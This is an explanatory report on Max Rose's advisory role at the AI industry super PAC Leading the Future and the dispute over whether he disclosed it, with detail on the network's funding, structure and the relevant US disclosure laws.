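# Max Rose's advisory role at an AI industry super PAC and the dispute over its disclosure

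## Who is Max Rose, and what are Leading the Future and VoteVets?

Max Rose is a former Democratic congressman from Staten Island, New York, and a senior adviser to VoteVets, a Democratic-aligned political group that backs veterans for office. In August 2026, Luke Goldstein of the investigative outlet The Lever wrote in a joint article with The American Prospect that Rose also advises Leading the Future, the AI industry's main super PAC. According to the article, this role was not disclosed in Rose's television appearances or op-eds. Rose and VoteVets did not respond to a request for comment.

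### Rose's career

Rose was born in Brooklyn in 1986 and became a US Army officer in 2010. He led a platoon in Afghanistan in 2012 and 2013, was wounded by a roadside bomb in Kandahar province, and received a Bronze Star and a Purple Heart. After about five years of active duty, he moved to the New York Army National Guard. He then worked for the Brooklyn district attorney and for a nonprofit that ran medical clinics.

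In 2018 Rose won New York's 11th congressional district, which covers Staten Island and part of southern Brooklyn, by 53% to 47% over the Republican incumbent, Dan Donovan. He served one term, from January 2019 to January 2021, and belonged to two moderate groups, the Problem Solvers Caucus and the Blue Dog Coalition. As chair of the House counterterrorism subcommittee, he held a hearing in 2019 where technology executives discussed using AI to remove terrorist content from social media. Nicole Malliotakis, a Republican state assemblywoman, beat him in November 2020.

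From January to July 2021, Rose advised the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, on COVID-19. He ran for his old seat in 2022 and lost to Malliotakis again, by more than 20 points. According to Goldstein, he was at VoteVets by 2024, after a period in the private sector. His work for Leading the Future must have begun later, since that organisation dates from August 2025. Goldstein credits The New York Times with first reporting the role, in May 2026. Goldstein's article describes Rose as an "adviser" to Leading the Future and also uses the term "operative", which is Goldstein's own characterisation.

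### Super PACs, independent expenditures and 501(c)(4) groups

A super PAC is a political committee that may take unlimited sums from people, companies and unions and spend them on advertising for or against candidates. Federal law caps donations to a candidate's own campaign, and a super PAC may not give money to a campaign or coordinate its spending with one. It must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the reports. The Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC* opened the way for this kind of spending. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a critical study by Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter rules, describes corporations and very rich individuals as a major and growing source of election money since the decision.

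An independent expenditure is spending that expressly supports or opposes a candidate, made without any campaign's involvement. Committees report these payments on a separate form within 24 or 48 hours and declare, under penalty of perjury, that they were not made in "cooperation, consultation, or concert" with a candidate, a party committee or an agent of either. This standard wording, which appears for example in Digital Freedom Fund's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), does not mention contact between outside groups.

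A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a tax-exempt advocacy organisation that can usually keep its donors' names private. Critics call money from these undisclosed donors "dark money". The group can run "issue ads" that praise or criticise a named candidate's record. According to the Washington news outlet NOTUS, if the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group only has to file an annual tax return showing the total it raised.

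### How Leading the Future is organised

Leading the Future uses both kinds of organisation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, described it at its launch in August 2025 as a $100 million network that would support AI-friendly candidates of both parties in state and federal races, and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. It planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

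Its two leaders come from opposite parties. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer and for Andrew Cuomo while Cuomo was governor of New York. Zac Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and runs Targeted Victory, a conservative consulting and public relations firm. The backers named at the launch were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity.

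The lead committee mainly passes money to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones, which buy the advertising. In early June 2026, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* still showed no independent expenditures by the lead committee itself. Think Big and American Mission each received $5 million on 15 December 2025, $5 million on 24 February 2026 and $10 million in the second quarter.

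With separate committees for each party, the same donors can pay for opposite partisan messages. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), written for the investigative group Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. A Think Big advertisement promoted Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, as having "fought back against MAGA". Another advertisement promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican whom the Leading the Future network also supported, as a "MAGA warrior".

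The network has two smaller electoral committees. American Mission Florida works at state level and received $3 million in early 2026. Building the Future, which supports candidates favourable to data centres, began advertising in mid-October 2026. Transformer reported that by 1 December it had made $2.51 million in independent expenditures, all for one Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, and listed its receipts as zero. The figures don't match because the receipts run only to the end of September, while committees report independent expenditures within days.

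Build American AI is the network's 501(c)(4). Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described it in October 2025 as an offshoot that would run issue ads for the industry's legislative agenda while the super PAC worked on elections. Leading the Future's FEC report lists a $500,000 donation to it that month, though a sentence in NOTUS can be read as saying that it received $5 million, as the two super PACs did. Its other donors are not public.

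Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile by a project that tracks political spending, argues that these layers obscure where the money began. That objection is only partly fair for the super PACs. FEC records show that Leading the Future is Think Big's main funder, and Leading the Future's own reports name Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans. Build American AI's money, however, can't be traced to its source. Separately, Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) accuses Think Big and American Mission of using shell companies to hide their payments to vendors.

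### What the network wants

Leading the Future wants a single federal AI law that would override differing state laws, an approach called preemption. Vlasto told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the candidates the group supports would help pass "a strong and smart national regulatory framework for AI". At the launch, he and Moffatt warned of opponents who would "erect a patchwork of regulation" and keep American workers from benefiting from AI. They also say rapid development and light regulation are necessary for economic security and the race against China.

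NOTUS called the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry "euphemism for blocking states' ability to enforce AI legislation". In an open letter, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, urged five House Democrats to disavow the network's support, arguing that its agenda would pass AI's rising costs to the public and benefit the wealthiest companies.

Much depends on what the federal law would contain, and past events give the critics some support. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported. The moratorium would have blocked state regulation without itself setting a federal standard. The Senate removed it after opposition from both parties, and a second attempt that year also failed. A national framework could be strict, and Vlasto and Moffatt have said that theirs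 should protect users, families and communities, but such statements leave open which duties companies would have.

Support from the network is therefore weak evidence of a candidate's own position. The network endorsed three Democrats in May 2026, and Axios noted that all three had said AI needs regulation, for reasons that included privacy, security, jobs and the environment.

### The Fairshake model

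The method comes from Fairshake, the super PAC the cryptocurrency industry used to intervene in the 2024 elections. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept (Sledge, 2026), the industry built up a very large reserve, used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation the companies disliked, and supported allies and possible allies in both parties.

Crypto groups spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democrat sceptical of the industry, and he lost. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, and she also lost. NOTUS reported that crypto super PACs spent more than $130 million on the 2024 general elections. Two Democratic senators they had supported, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, later voted for major cryptocurrency legislation.

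It is harder to tell how much the money achieved. Brown might have lost anyway, as a Democrat in a state that Donald Trump carried comfortably, and industries tend to support politicians who already agree with them. But a reserve like this can also influence legislators who are never targeted, if they believe they might be. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded the rival AI network Public First, said he wanted politicians to stop fearing that a "Death Star" would arrive and "destroy you if you even engage the AI policy question".

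Leading the Future copied Fairshake's approach of keeping a large reserve and backing both parties, and it involves some of the same people. Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors. Vlasto was Fairshake's spokesman, and Goldstein writes that he still advises it, though NOTUS calls him a former adviser. An early target of the Leading the Future network was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress.

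The public mood was less favourable to AI than it had been to crypto. A Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center found 70% of Americans opposed to AI data centres in their area. Sledge calculated in late October 2026 that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

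### Donors and finances

The committee's first FEC report, Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), covers 15 August to 31 December 2025. The committee took in $50.3 million, paid out $11.0 million and finished the year with $39.3 million. Almost all the income came from two sources. An Andreessen Horowitz company gave $25 million on 22 August, which the committee attributed equally to the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each in September. Perplexity gave $100,000, and the rest was bank interest.

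Of the $11.0 million that left the account, $10 million went to Think Big and American Mission, and $500,000 went to Build American AI. Running costs came to about $539,000, nearly all of it paid to four firms for management consulting, legal work, compliance and polling.

Lonsdale and Conway are often listed among the group's main donors, but their recorded gifts are far smaller and went to its affiliates. Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and Lonsdale's company gave $250,000 to American Mission.

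In February 2026 Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $12.5 million each. They and their firm were the only donors of that quarter's $25 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and the committee had about $51 million at the end of March. By the end of June its balance had fallen to $31.5 million, after $20 million in transfers described in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The latest balance for the whole network is $34 million in October, according to the account of Sledge's findings in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

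The large gifts seem to have stopped in February. In late November, Citation Needed still listed $75.1 million in contributions to the lead committee, the sum of $50.1 million from 2025 and $25 million from early 2026. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported in early October that Brockman had told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million and had called the matter a distraction. Dayen (2026), in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag*, saw a wider retreat, in which the industry's richest figures held back because their money might hurt a candidate more than it helped. After the November elections, Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed lost.

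By then the network had made $37.3 million of independent expenditures across 50 races, by Citation Needed's count. It spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans, $10.3 million supporting Democrats, and $8.2 million opposing Bores. Citation Needed's profile also lists the network's remaining cash as zero. That would mean tens of millions of dollars had left the accounts in a few weeks, so the profile is more likely missing data.

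### Why the published totals differ

Articles about Leading the Future give very different figures for its size, often without saying what they include.

| Published total | What it counts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50.3 million | Receipts of the lead committee alone | 31 December 2025 | Leading the Future |
| $75.5 million | Receipts of the lead committee alone | 31 March 2026 | Transformer |
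| $80.8 million | Contributions to the lead committee, Think Big and American Mission | Late November 2026 | Citation Needed |
| $125 million | The network's own figure, nonprofits included | End of 2025 | NOTUS |
| More than $140 million | The network's own figure, affiliates included | April 2026 | Axios |
| More than $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated groups, including Anthropic's | September 2026 | Campaign Legal Center |

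Goldstein's $75 million figure for "the Leading the Future network" matches the receipts of the lead committee alone. This error makes little difference for the super PACs, since they have few other donors. Citation Needed's $80.8 million total appears to count $5 million twice, because it includes $5.5 million for Think Big, and $5 million of what Think Big raised in 2025 was a transfer from Leading the Future. Without that transfer, outside contributions to the three committees come to about $75.9 million.

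The $125 million is harder to reconcile with the records. The network said it had raised that much in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left. But Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) added up the FEC filings of the network's super PACs and found $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in hand. If the full $125 million had arrived, the nonprofit side must have taken in about $74 million and spent about $54 million of it in under five months.

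The figure more likely included pledges. Between January and April the network's own total rose by roughly $15 million, from $125 million to "more than $140 million", while Andreessen Horowitz and its founders alone paid in $25 million. Some of that $25 million had probably been counted in the earlier total as a pledge. Brockman's second $25 million may have been counted too, in which case part of the $125 million never arrived. Build American AI's accounts could settle the question, but they are not public in enough detail.

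### VoteVets

VoteVets has a narrower purpose, which is to support veterans who run for office. In the 2026 elections it backed Democrats, including four House candidates from New York, Ohio, Colorado and North Carolina, whom it endorsed as part of what it called a larger effort to elect more veterans to Congress. Goldstein puts its funds for the 2026 elections at $20 million, about a quarter of what the Leading the Future super PACs raised. He reports that it often spends in Democratic primaries alongside groups tied to the party's leadership, and that several of its candidates, including Luke Bronin in Connecticut and Cait Conley in New York, defeated more progressive opponents. Its vice chair is Peter Kauffmann. Rose's title is "Senior Advisor", and he spoke for VoteVets in its announcement of the four endorsements, calling veterans the "most trusted and effective messengers" of the election.

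## What did the report say, and how well do the records support it?

Goldstein's article, "Vets for AI", appeared on 31 August 2026. It begins with Rose on cable news, praising Luke Bronin, Cait Conley and other moderate Democrats who had won primaries with help from VoteVets' money. Goldstein then turns to Rose's work for Leading the Future, calling it "less well known", and presents him as a commentator whose audience did not know about his tie to the AI industry. Much of the rest is about VoteVets, its donors and its place in the Democratic Party.

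The article makes four claims about Rose himself: he advises Leading the Future, he never disclosed this on television, he did not disclose it in his op-eds either, and his view of AI has changed since he was in Congress. Goldstein bases the first claim on earlier reporting by The New York Times and the other three on a few quotations.

The American Prospect is a progressive magazine, and The Lever describes its mission as holding powerful people and corporations accountable. The only outside critic in the article is Usamah Andrabi, a spokesperson for Justice Democrats, which works to elect progressives and so has a stake in primaries where VoteVets supports moderates. Andrabi complained of a "revolving door between the Democratic establishment and corporate lobbies". That phrase usually describes officials who leave government for an industry they used to oversee. It fits Rose only loosely,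 since he left the Pentagon four years before Leading the Future existed. Andrabi is a political opponent giving an opinion, and the comments add no new facts about Rose's work. Goldstein explains what Justice Democrats is for, so readers can take that into account.

### The role at Leading the Future

The Times article was Theodore Schleifer's piece on the rival AI super PACs, "They Are Top Spenders in the Midterms. And They Hate Each Other", published on 30 May 2026. Goldstein attributes one fact about Rose to the newspaper, that he "has been an adviser" to Leading the Future.

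Goldstein does not say when Rose started, what his duties were, or whether and how much he was paid. An adviser could be a consultant who helps choose which candidates to attack, or a former congressman who takes an occasional phone call unpaid. The consultant would have a much larger stake in what he said about AI in public. Goldstein's word "operative" suggests a role closer to the consultant's, but the article contains no evidence about Rose's duties that would justify the stronger word.

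The Times article narrows his start date to the roughly nine months between Leading the Future's launch and 30 May 2026. The phrase "has been" leaves some doubt about whether he was still advising at the end of August, though Goldstein later describes him as an adviser "now".

Goldstein writes that Leading the Future "could also have tapped Rose" to strengthen the industry's ties with senior Democrats. This is plausible, since the network wants allies in both parties and Rose knows many Democrats. But it is a guess, and Goldstein quotes nobody from either organisation to support it. Rose had also dealt with technology companies while in Congress, which might have been reason enough to ask him.

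One of the country's largest newspapers had reported Rose's role three months before Goldstein wrote. The remaining complaint is that Rose's audiences did not hear about it when they listened to him or read his work. Someone watching a cable interview in July would have known about the role only if they had seen the Times article or looked Rose up.

The date also affects who was responsible for any omission. Before 30 May, a television producer or opinion editor might have been able to learn about the role only from Rose. After that date, an ordinary background check could have revealed it, so the outlet would share responsibility for leaving it out. Goldstein does not separate appearances before the Times article from those after it.

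### The television appearances

Goldstein claims that Rose's position was "never disclosed in his television appearances". The article describes Rose as a frequent cable news guest during the 2026 campaign, but it quotes him only from MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) and does not name a programme or give a broadcast date.

Neither of the two MS NOW quotations is about AI. In one, Rose praises the candidates as "phenomenal public servants" and says what matters is whether they have new ideas and will shake up the system. In the other, he denies that the party is divided between left and middle. Goldstein uses this second remark to argue that Rose has softened towards the left since 2019, when he publicly challenged the party's "socialist" wing to run someone against him in a primary. The remark is evidence about his politics and his work for VoteVets, and has no obvious connection to Leading the Future.

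Proving that Rose never disclosed the role would require a full list of his appearances since he took it on, and a recording of each one. Transcripts would not be enough, because channels often identify guests in on-screen captions. A reviewer would have to check those as well as the host's introduction and what Rose said. The article does not describe a review of this kind. Goldstein may have watched many interviews and found no disclosure in any, which would be good evidence of a pattern but would not prove that Rose never disclosed the role.

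A single clip would also be enough to disprove the claim. If Rose had one, he could easily have sent it to Goldstein, so his failure to reply counts in the article's favour. It counts only slightly, because people in politics ignore questions from unfriendly reporters for many reasons.

The episode notes for *Max Rose*, from the podcast The Back Room with Andy Ostroy, introduce Rose as a former member of Congress and a senior adviser to VoteVets. They list his military service, his committees and his time at the Defense Department, but do not mention Leading the Future. The notes are undated. They refer to recent election results and to what Democrats must do to win the 2026 midterms, so the episode could have been recorded after the elections of either 2024 or 2025. If it was recorded in 2024, Leading the Future did not exist yet and there was nothing to disclose.

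The role's relevance to viewers also depends on what Rose was discussing. They have an obvious reason to want to know about it if he is discussing AI or AI regulation. They also have a direct interest if he is discussing a race that the super PAC network was trying to influence, such as Alex Bores's primary in New York's 12th district, even if nobody mentions AI. The role is less relevant to his praise for Bronin and Conley. VoteVets' own spending on both candidates is more relevant there, and Goldstein does not report whether MS NOW told viewers about Rose's position at VoteVets.

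In the quoted television interviews, Rose discussed Democratic primaries while a group he advised was spending heavily in some of them. The interviews don't show him promoting the AI industry while hiding a connection to it. A stronger case would need an interview in which AI or one of Think Big's races came up.

### The op-eds

The claim about op-eds is narrower and potentially more serious, because the subject was AI itself. Goldstein's phrase "op-ed pages where he pens defenses of Silicon Valley" suggests several articles, but he quotes only one. It appeared in the Washington Reporter, which Goldstein describes as a right-wing news outlet that "did not disclose the author's ties to the industry".

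In the first of the two quoted sentences, Rose wrote that the "last consumer tech generation optimized for clicks and attention", and in the second that "AI is being applied to problems we have actually wanted technology to solve". Goldstein summarises the message as a warning to lawmakers not to dismiss AI's potential.

"Defenses of Silicon Valley" fairly describes the second sentence but is an odd label for the first, in which Rose criticises the products that made several of Silicon Valley's largest companies rich. He was defending AI by contrasting it with social media. Neither sentence mentions state AI laws, preemption or any candidate, so the quotations do not show him arguing for Leading the Future's specific demands.

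Even so, the omission would matter, because Leading the Future exists to influence what lawmakers do about AI, and one of its advisers was telling lawmakers how to think about AI. Readers of a conservative outlet might also give extra weight to praise for AI from a former Democratic congressman, since he would seem to have no partisan reason to agree with them. They might have read him differently if they had known he advised an industry-funded group.

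Goldstein's text gives neither the op-ed's publication date nor its author line, the short note that tells readers who the writer is. Those two details would largely settle this claim. If the op-ed came out before Rose became an adviser, he had no role to disclose. Goldstein's wording ("Now, as an adviser") places it during his time there, but the text doesn't date the op-ed or the start of the role, so readers can't check the order. The author line might have described Rose only as a former congressman, or it might also have mentioned VoteVets. If it did mention VoteVets, the omission of Leading the Future would look more like a choice, because the line would have included one current political role and left out the other.

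It would still be unclear who chose to leave out the role. Opinion editors usually write the author line from information that the contributor supplies. Rose may not have told the Washington Reporter about the role, or he may have told the editors and they left it out. In that sentence, Goldstein faults the outlet but does not report what Rose told it. The article also contains no evidence that Leading the Future commissioned, drafted or paid for the op-ed.

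The op-ed claim is still the easiest of the disclosure claims to verify, because the published text is fixed and Goldstein says specifically what it left out. It therefore deserves more confidence than the claim about television. But it supports a finding about only one op-ed, and the plural "op-ed pages" needs at least one more example.

### The 2019 hearing and Rose's view of AI

Goldstein's fourth claim is that Rose has "apparently shifted his views on the technology". As evidence, Goldstein contrasts the op-ed with a remark from 2019, when Rose, then a subcommittee chair, accused social media companies of a "libertarian, technocratic elitism" centred on "the claim that AI can accomplish everything".

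On 15 March 2019, a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the shooting live on Facebook. Rose (2019) raised the attack in *Hearing Statement of Intelligence and Counterterrorism Chairman Max Rose (D-NY)*, at the start of the subcommittee's hearing on 25 June. He said that the companies' use of AI to find and remove terrorist material had produced "mixed results at best", and that AI was "not up to the task".

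Goldstein writes that Rose "convened a hearing with tech executives", which seems to combine two hearings held on consecutive days. Rose presided over the first, according to the transcript in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Counterterrorism* (2019). Its witnesses included researchers from outside the tech companies. Ben Buchanan of Georgetown University, in *Testimony Before House Homeland Security Committee* (2019), discussed how AI could be used both to moderate content and to radicalise people. Stamos (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Counterterrorism*, testified as director of the Stanford Internet Observatory. He had been Facebook's chief security officer until the previous year, which may explain part of the confusion.

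The full Homeland Security Committee, chaired by Bennie Thompson, held a hearing with the companies the next day. According to The American Spectator's *Social Media Companies Barraged by Homeland Security Committee*, the witnesses were spokespeople from Google, Facebook and Twitter, and Nadine Strossen, a law professor and former president of the American Civil Liberties Union. Rose confronted them with a public Facebook group for members of al-Qaeda. The Benton Institute's *Tech giants pressed in House hearing on policing extremist content* described his criticism as some of the sharpest that day, and quoted him saying that the firms offered "technocratic" explanations while "people are being killed".

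The mix-up doesn't change what Rose thought in June 2019. He was clearly hostile to the social media companies and thought they were using AI as an excuse. Whether this conflicts with the op-ed is a separate question.

His doubts in 2019 were about AI's failure to catch terrorist content. The same opening statement begins by saying that AI "can perform a myriad of complex tasks that formerly required a human being". A person can believe that AI is bad at moderating social media and good at, say, finding new drugs. Such doubts were also common at the time. The News Media Alliance's *House Holds a Hearing on Terrorism Content and Misinformation on Social Media* reports that even the platforms' own representatives described their efforts as a work in progress.

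AI also improved enormously between the two statements, so someone who called it inadequate in 2019 and promising in 2026 may have changed his mind because the technology got better. Rose has also been somewhat consistent in his dislike of social media. The op-ed complains about technology built for "clicks and attention", a criticism of the same kind of company he attacked in Congress.

Goldstein's claim is stronger as a point about emphasis. Rose warned in 2019 that companies were promising too much, but in the op-ed he warned lawmakers against expecting too little. These warnings are compatible, but the later one helps the industry whereas the earlier one made things harder for it, and a reader could reasonably want to know what happened in between.

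The article does not establish that the advisory role caused the change. Rose might have become more hopeful about AI first and joined Leading the Future because of it, just as the group looks for candidates who already favour its aims. Determining which came first would require statements Rose made about AI after 2019 and before he became an adviser, and Goldstein quotes none. The quoted remarks from 2019 and 2026 also do not show whether Rose agrees with Leading the Future that federal law should override the states, since someone can be enthusiastic about AI and still want states to regulate it strictly.

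### Responses

The article carries no correction, and no later reply from Rose or VoteVets. Their silence neither confirms nor contradicts the claims about disclosure.

Goldstein does not mention asking Leading the Future, MS NOW or the Washington Reporter for comment. Leading the Future would know when Rose started, what he did and whether it paid him. MS NOW could have said what its staff knew about the role when they invited him, and the Washington Reporter's editors could have said what Rose told them before they published his op-ed.

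## Was anyone required to disclose the role?

On the facts reported so far, no federal law required Rose, MS NOW or the Washington Reporter to tell viewers or readers that he advised Leading the Future. The laws that might seem to apply cover contacts with officials, payments for airtime, advertising, and work for foreign interests. Journalists' standards are broader and would probably have called for disclosure alongside the op-ed, but they are voluntary.

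### Limits on former officials

Rose has held two federal posts, and each came with restrictions on what he could do after leaving. For one year after leaving office, 18 U.S.C. 207 bars former House members from contacting members or staff of Congress on someone else's behalf to influence official action (House Ethics Committee, 2024). Rose's year ended in January 2022, more than three years before Leading the Future existed.

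The same statute's one-year restriction on "aiding or advising" sounds closer to what Rose does, but it concerns trade and treaty negotiations, and it has expired for him too.

His work at the Defense Department in 2021 brought other limits. The Congressional Research Service (2007) described a lifetime ban on "switching sides", which bars former officials from representing a private party on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they worked on personally for the government. A two-year ban covers matters that were under their official responsibility, and senior officials must also wait one or two years before lobbying their old colleagues. Rose left in July 2021, so only the lifetime ban could still apply. He would break it only by representing someone before the government on a specific matter from his COVID-19 work, and nothing suggests that he has.

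All of these restrictions concern dealings with the government, so Rose could have praised a client on television without breaking section 207, even in his first month out of Congress.

### Lobbying law

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires lobbyists to register publicly. The statute, as reproduced on the U.S. Senate's *Definitions* page, defines a client as a person or organisation that pays someone to lobby on its behalf. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, someone is a lobbyist only if the client pays them, they make at least two lobbying contacts, and lobbying makes up at least 20% of their work for that client over a three-month period. The U.S. House of Representatives defines a lobbying contact as a spoken, written or electronic communication to a covered official on a client's behalf.

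Preparation and research for these contacts count towards the 20%. But an adviser who only prepared other people to meet legislators would not be a lobbyist, because he would have made no contacts himself. The definition requires both contact and payment, and Goldstein does not report that Rose contacted any official for Leading the Future or that the super PAC paid him.

The Act does not treat statements as lobbying if they are made in a published article or speech, or through radio, television, cable or another mass medium. This exception covers both kinds of statement at issue here, even though the op-ed was aimed at lawmakers.

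If Rose did qualify as a lobbyist, the U.S. Code would have required him or his employer to register within 45 days of his first lobbying contact, or of being hired to make one. A producer could then have found his name in a public database, but Rose would still have had no duty to mention the registration on air.

### Payments for airtime

Under 47 U.S.C. 317, a station that accepts money, services or anything else of value in return for broadcasting something must tell the audience that it was paid for. A companion provision, 47 U.S.C. 508, covers payments that bypass the station. Anyone who pays or accepts money to put material into a programme must disclose this before the broadcast, so that the information reaches the station. Congress added this rule in 1960, after record companies were caught secretly paying disc jockeys to play their songs. Breaking it is a crime punishable by up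 to a year in prison.

Both provisions refer to a "radio station", which includes broadcast television, but MS NOW is a cable channel. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has a separate sponsorship rule for programming that a cable system originates and controls itself. MS NOW makes its own programmes and supplies them to cable companies, so on the usual reading the rule does not apply to it. The FCC has no such rule for op-eds in a news outlet like the Washington Reporter.

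If Rose had appeared on a broadcast network, disclosure would have been required only if someone had paid for the material to be included. An outside job is not in itself a payment for airtime, even if it gives a guest a reason to favour one side. Disclosure might have been required if Leading the Future had paid Rose specifically to go on a broadcast programme and deliver its message, but Goldstein does not allege this.

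Armstrong Williams, a conservative commentator, had such an arrangement. The Education Department, through a public relations firm, funded a contract worth about $240,000 for him to promote the No Child Left Behind education law. In 2007 the FCC proposed fines against two companies whose stations had aired his programmes without identifying the sponsor. Williams's contract specified the message and the payment for promoting it, but the public record about Rose shows no contract or payment.

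### Advertising rules and foreign agents

Under the Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides, a person who endorses a product should disclose any connection with the seller that the audience would not expect and that might affect its trust in the endorsement. This can apply to interviews, as in the guides' example of a tennis player who praises an eye surgery clinic on a talk show without mentioning her contract with it.

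The guides explain how the commission applies its general ban on deceptive commercial practices. They have no legal force of their own, and they cover marketing. In the quoted sentences, Rose praised AI as a technology without recommending a product. Leading the Future sells nothing and exists to influence elections and legislation. The guides would be relevant if one of the group's corporate donors had paid Rose to recommend that donor's software.

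Campaign finance law also requires "paid for by" notices on political advertisements that a committee pays to place. The law separately exempts news and commentary, so an ordinary interview or an op-ed that an outlet chooses to publish needs no notice.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 comes closest to the duty that Rose's critics might want. It requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign government, party, company or other foreign principal to register with the Justice Department. They must also label material they distribute for that principal with a conspicuous statement that names the principal and says more information is on file with the department. The regulations extend the labeling rule to broadcasts.

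Unlike lobbying law, this statute can apply to someone who is unpaid, and the label reaches the audience with the message. But the known backers of Leading the Future are American companies and individuals, and Congress has created no general equivalent for people who speak for domestic interests. Such a law would face a serious First Amendment challenge because it would require Americans to attach a statement to their political opinions.

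### The Pentagon's television analysts

The best-known precedent involved retired military officers. In April 2008 David Barstow of The New York Times reported that the Defense Department had cultivated more than 75 of them, many of whom appeared on television as independent analysts of the Iraq war. Officials gave them private briefings, talking points and trips to Iraq and Guantánamo Bay. The department called them "message force multipliers" in internal documents.

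Viewers did not know about this coaching and usually did not know about the analysts' business interests. Most analysts had ties to military contractors as executives, board members, lobbyists or consultants, and some of those firms stood to gain from the policies under discussion. CNN told Barstow that it had not known the extent of one analyst's work for a contractor and that it ended its relationship with the analyst when it found out.

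Three government bodies looked into the programme:

- The FCC sent letters of inquiry to networks and analysts, asking whether they had broken the sponsorship rules. It is not known to have penalised anyone.
- The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined whether the department had broken a ban on using public money for propaganda. In July 2009 it found no violation, partly because it had no evidence that the department paid the officers for favourable commentary.
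- The Defense Department's inspector general cleared the programme in January 2009, then withdrew the report that May because it contained errors, including about the analysts' contractor ties. A second report in 2011 again found no breach of the department's rules.

The evidence in that case was much stronger than anything published about Rose. Barstow had thousands of pages of internal documents, and the analysts were discussing wars from which some of their clients profited. Two of the three inquiries examined how the government had used its own resources, which would not be an issue with a private super PAC. The third depended on payment for broadcast material. None of them had the power to punish a commentator just for not disclosing a consulting job.

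The article still had an effect. The Pentagon suspended the briefings within days, well before any of the inquiries had finished.

### Payments in the campaign finance records

Campaign finance law can help answer whether Leading the Future paid Rose, which is a separate question from whether he had to mention the role. A super PAC that pays one person or company a total of more than $200 in a calendar year must report the recipient's name and address, and the date, amount and purpose of each payment.

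Leading the Future did not list Rose among the seven recipients in its report for 2025. Three were other parts of the network, and the other four were firms it paid for consulting, legal work, compliance and polling. Those firms received all but $100 of what it spent on running costs, which rules out a direct payment of any significant size to Rose in that period.

The report ends on 31 December 2025, so it does not show whether Leading the Future paid Rose in 2026, the year the Times reported his role.

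Prusik Partners LLC, a company with a Nevada address, received the most of the four firms, about $386,000 or 72% of the running costs. The committee described the payments mostly as management consulting, often combined in one entry with legal fees, website services, travel or bank charges. These descriptions suggest that Prusik was passing on some bills from other businesses. The committee did not name any such businesses or say whether Prusik used outside consultants. There is no evidence connecting Rose to Prusik, but these entries show that a payee's name may reveal little about who did the work.

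The FEC has generally allowed committees not to list the subcontractors their vendors pay while carrying out a contract. It took this position in a 1983 advisory opinion requested by Walter Mondale's presidential campaign about its media vendor. The vendor was separate from the campaign, negotiated with it at arm's length and expected to have other clients.

Payments by a 501(c)(4) such as Build American AI are even harder to trace. The group does not itemise its ordinary expenses for the FEC. Its annual tax return must list its officers and directors with their pay, but it includes other staff and contractors only if they are among the highest paid and received more than $100,000. An adviser on $90,000 a year could legally be missing from both records.

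An unpaid adviser would not appear in the records either. Rose may therefore have volunteered, been paid in 2026, or been paid through another organisation, and the records give no good reason to prefer one of these explanations.

### The complaint against American Mission and Think Big

On 5 May, Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed its shell-company complaint with the FEC against Think Big, American Mission and their treasurers. The complaint does not name Rose or make any allegation about payments to advisers.

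It concerns two companies that received nearly all of the committees' spending up to late April.

| | Think Big | American Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Total reported spending | $6,715,802 | $4,366,188 |
| Main recipient | Lantern Production Consultants LLC | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC |
| Amount paid to it | $6,499,447 | $4,152,882 |
| Share of total | 96.8% | 95.1% |

The complaint's 94.4% figure for American Mission's share covers only its independent expenditures and leaves out almost $30,000 in overheads. The complaint also appears to count $50 million twice in its list of Leading the Future's donors, once under Andreessen Horowitz and again under the firm's two founders. Neither slip affects the main allegation.

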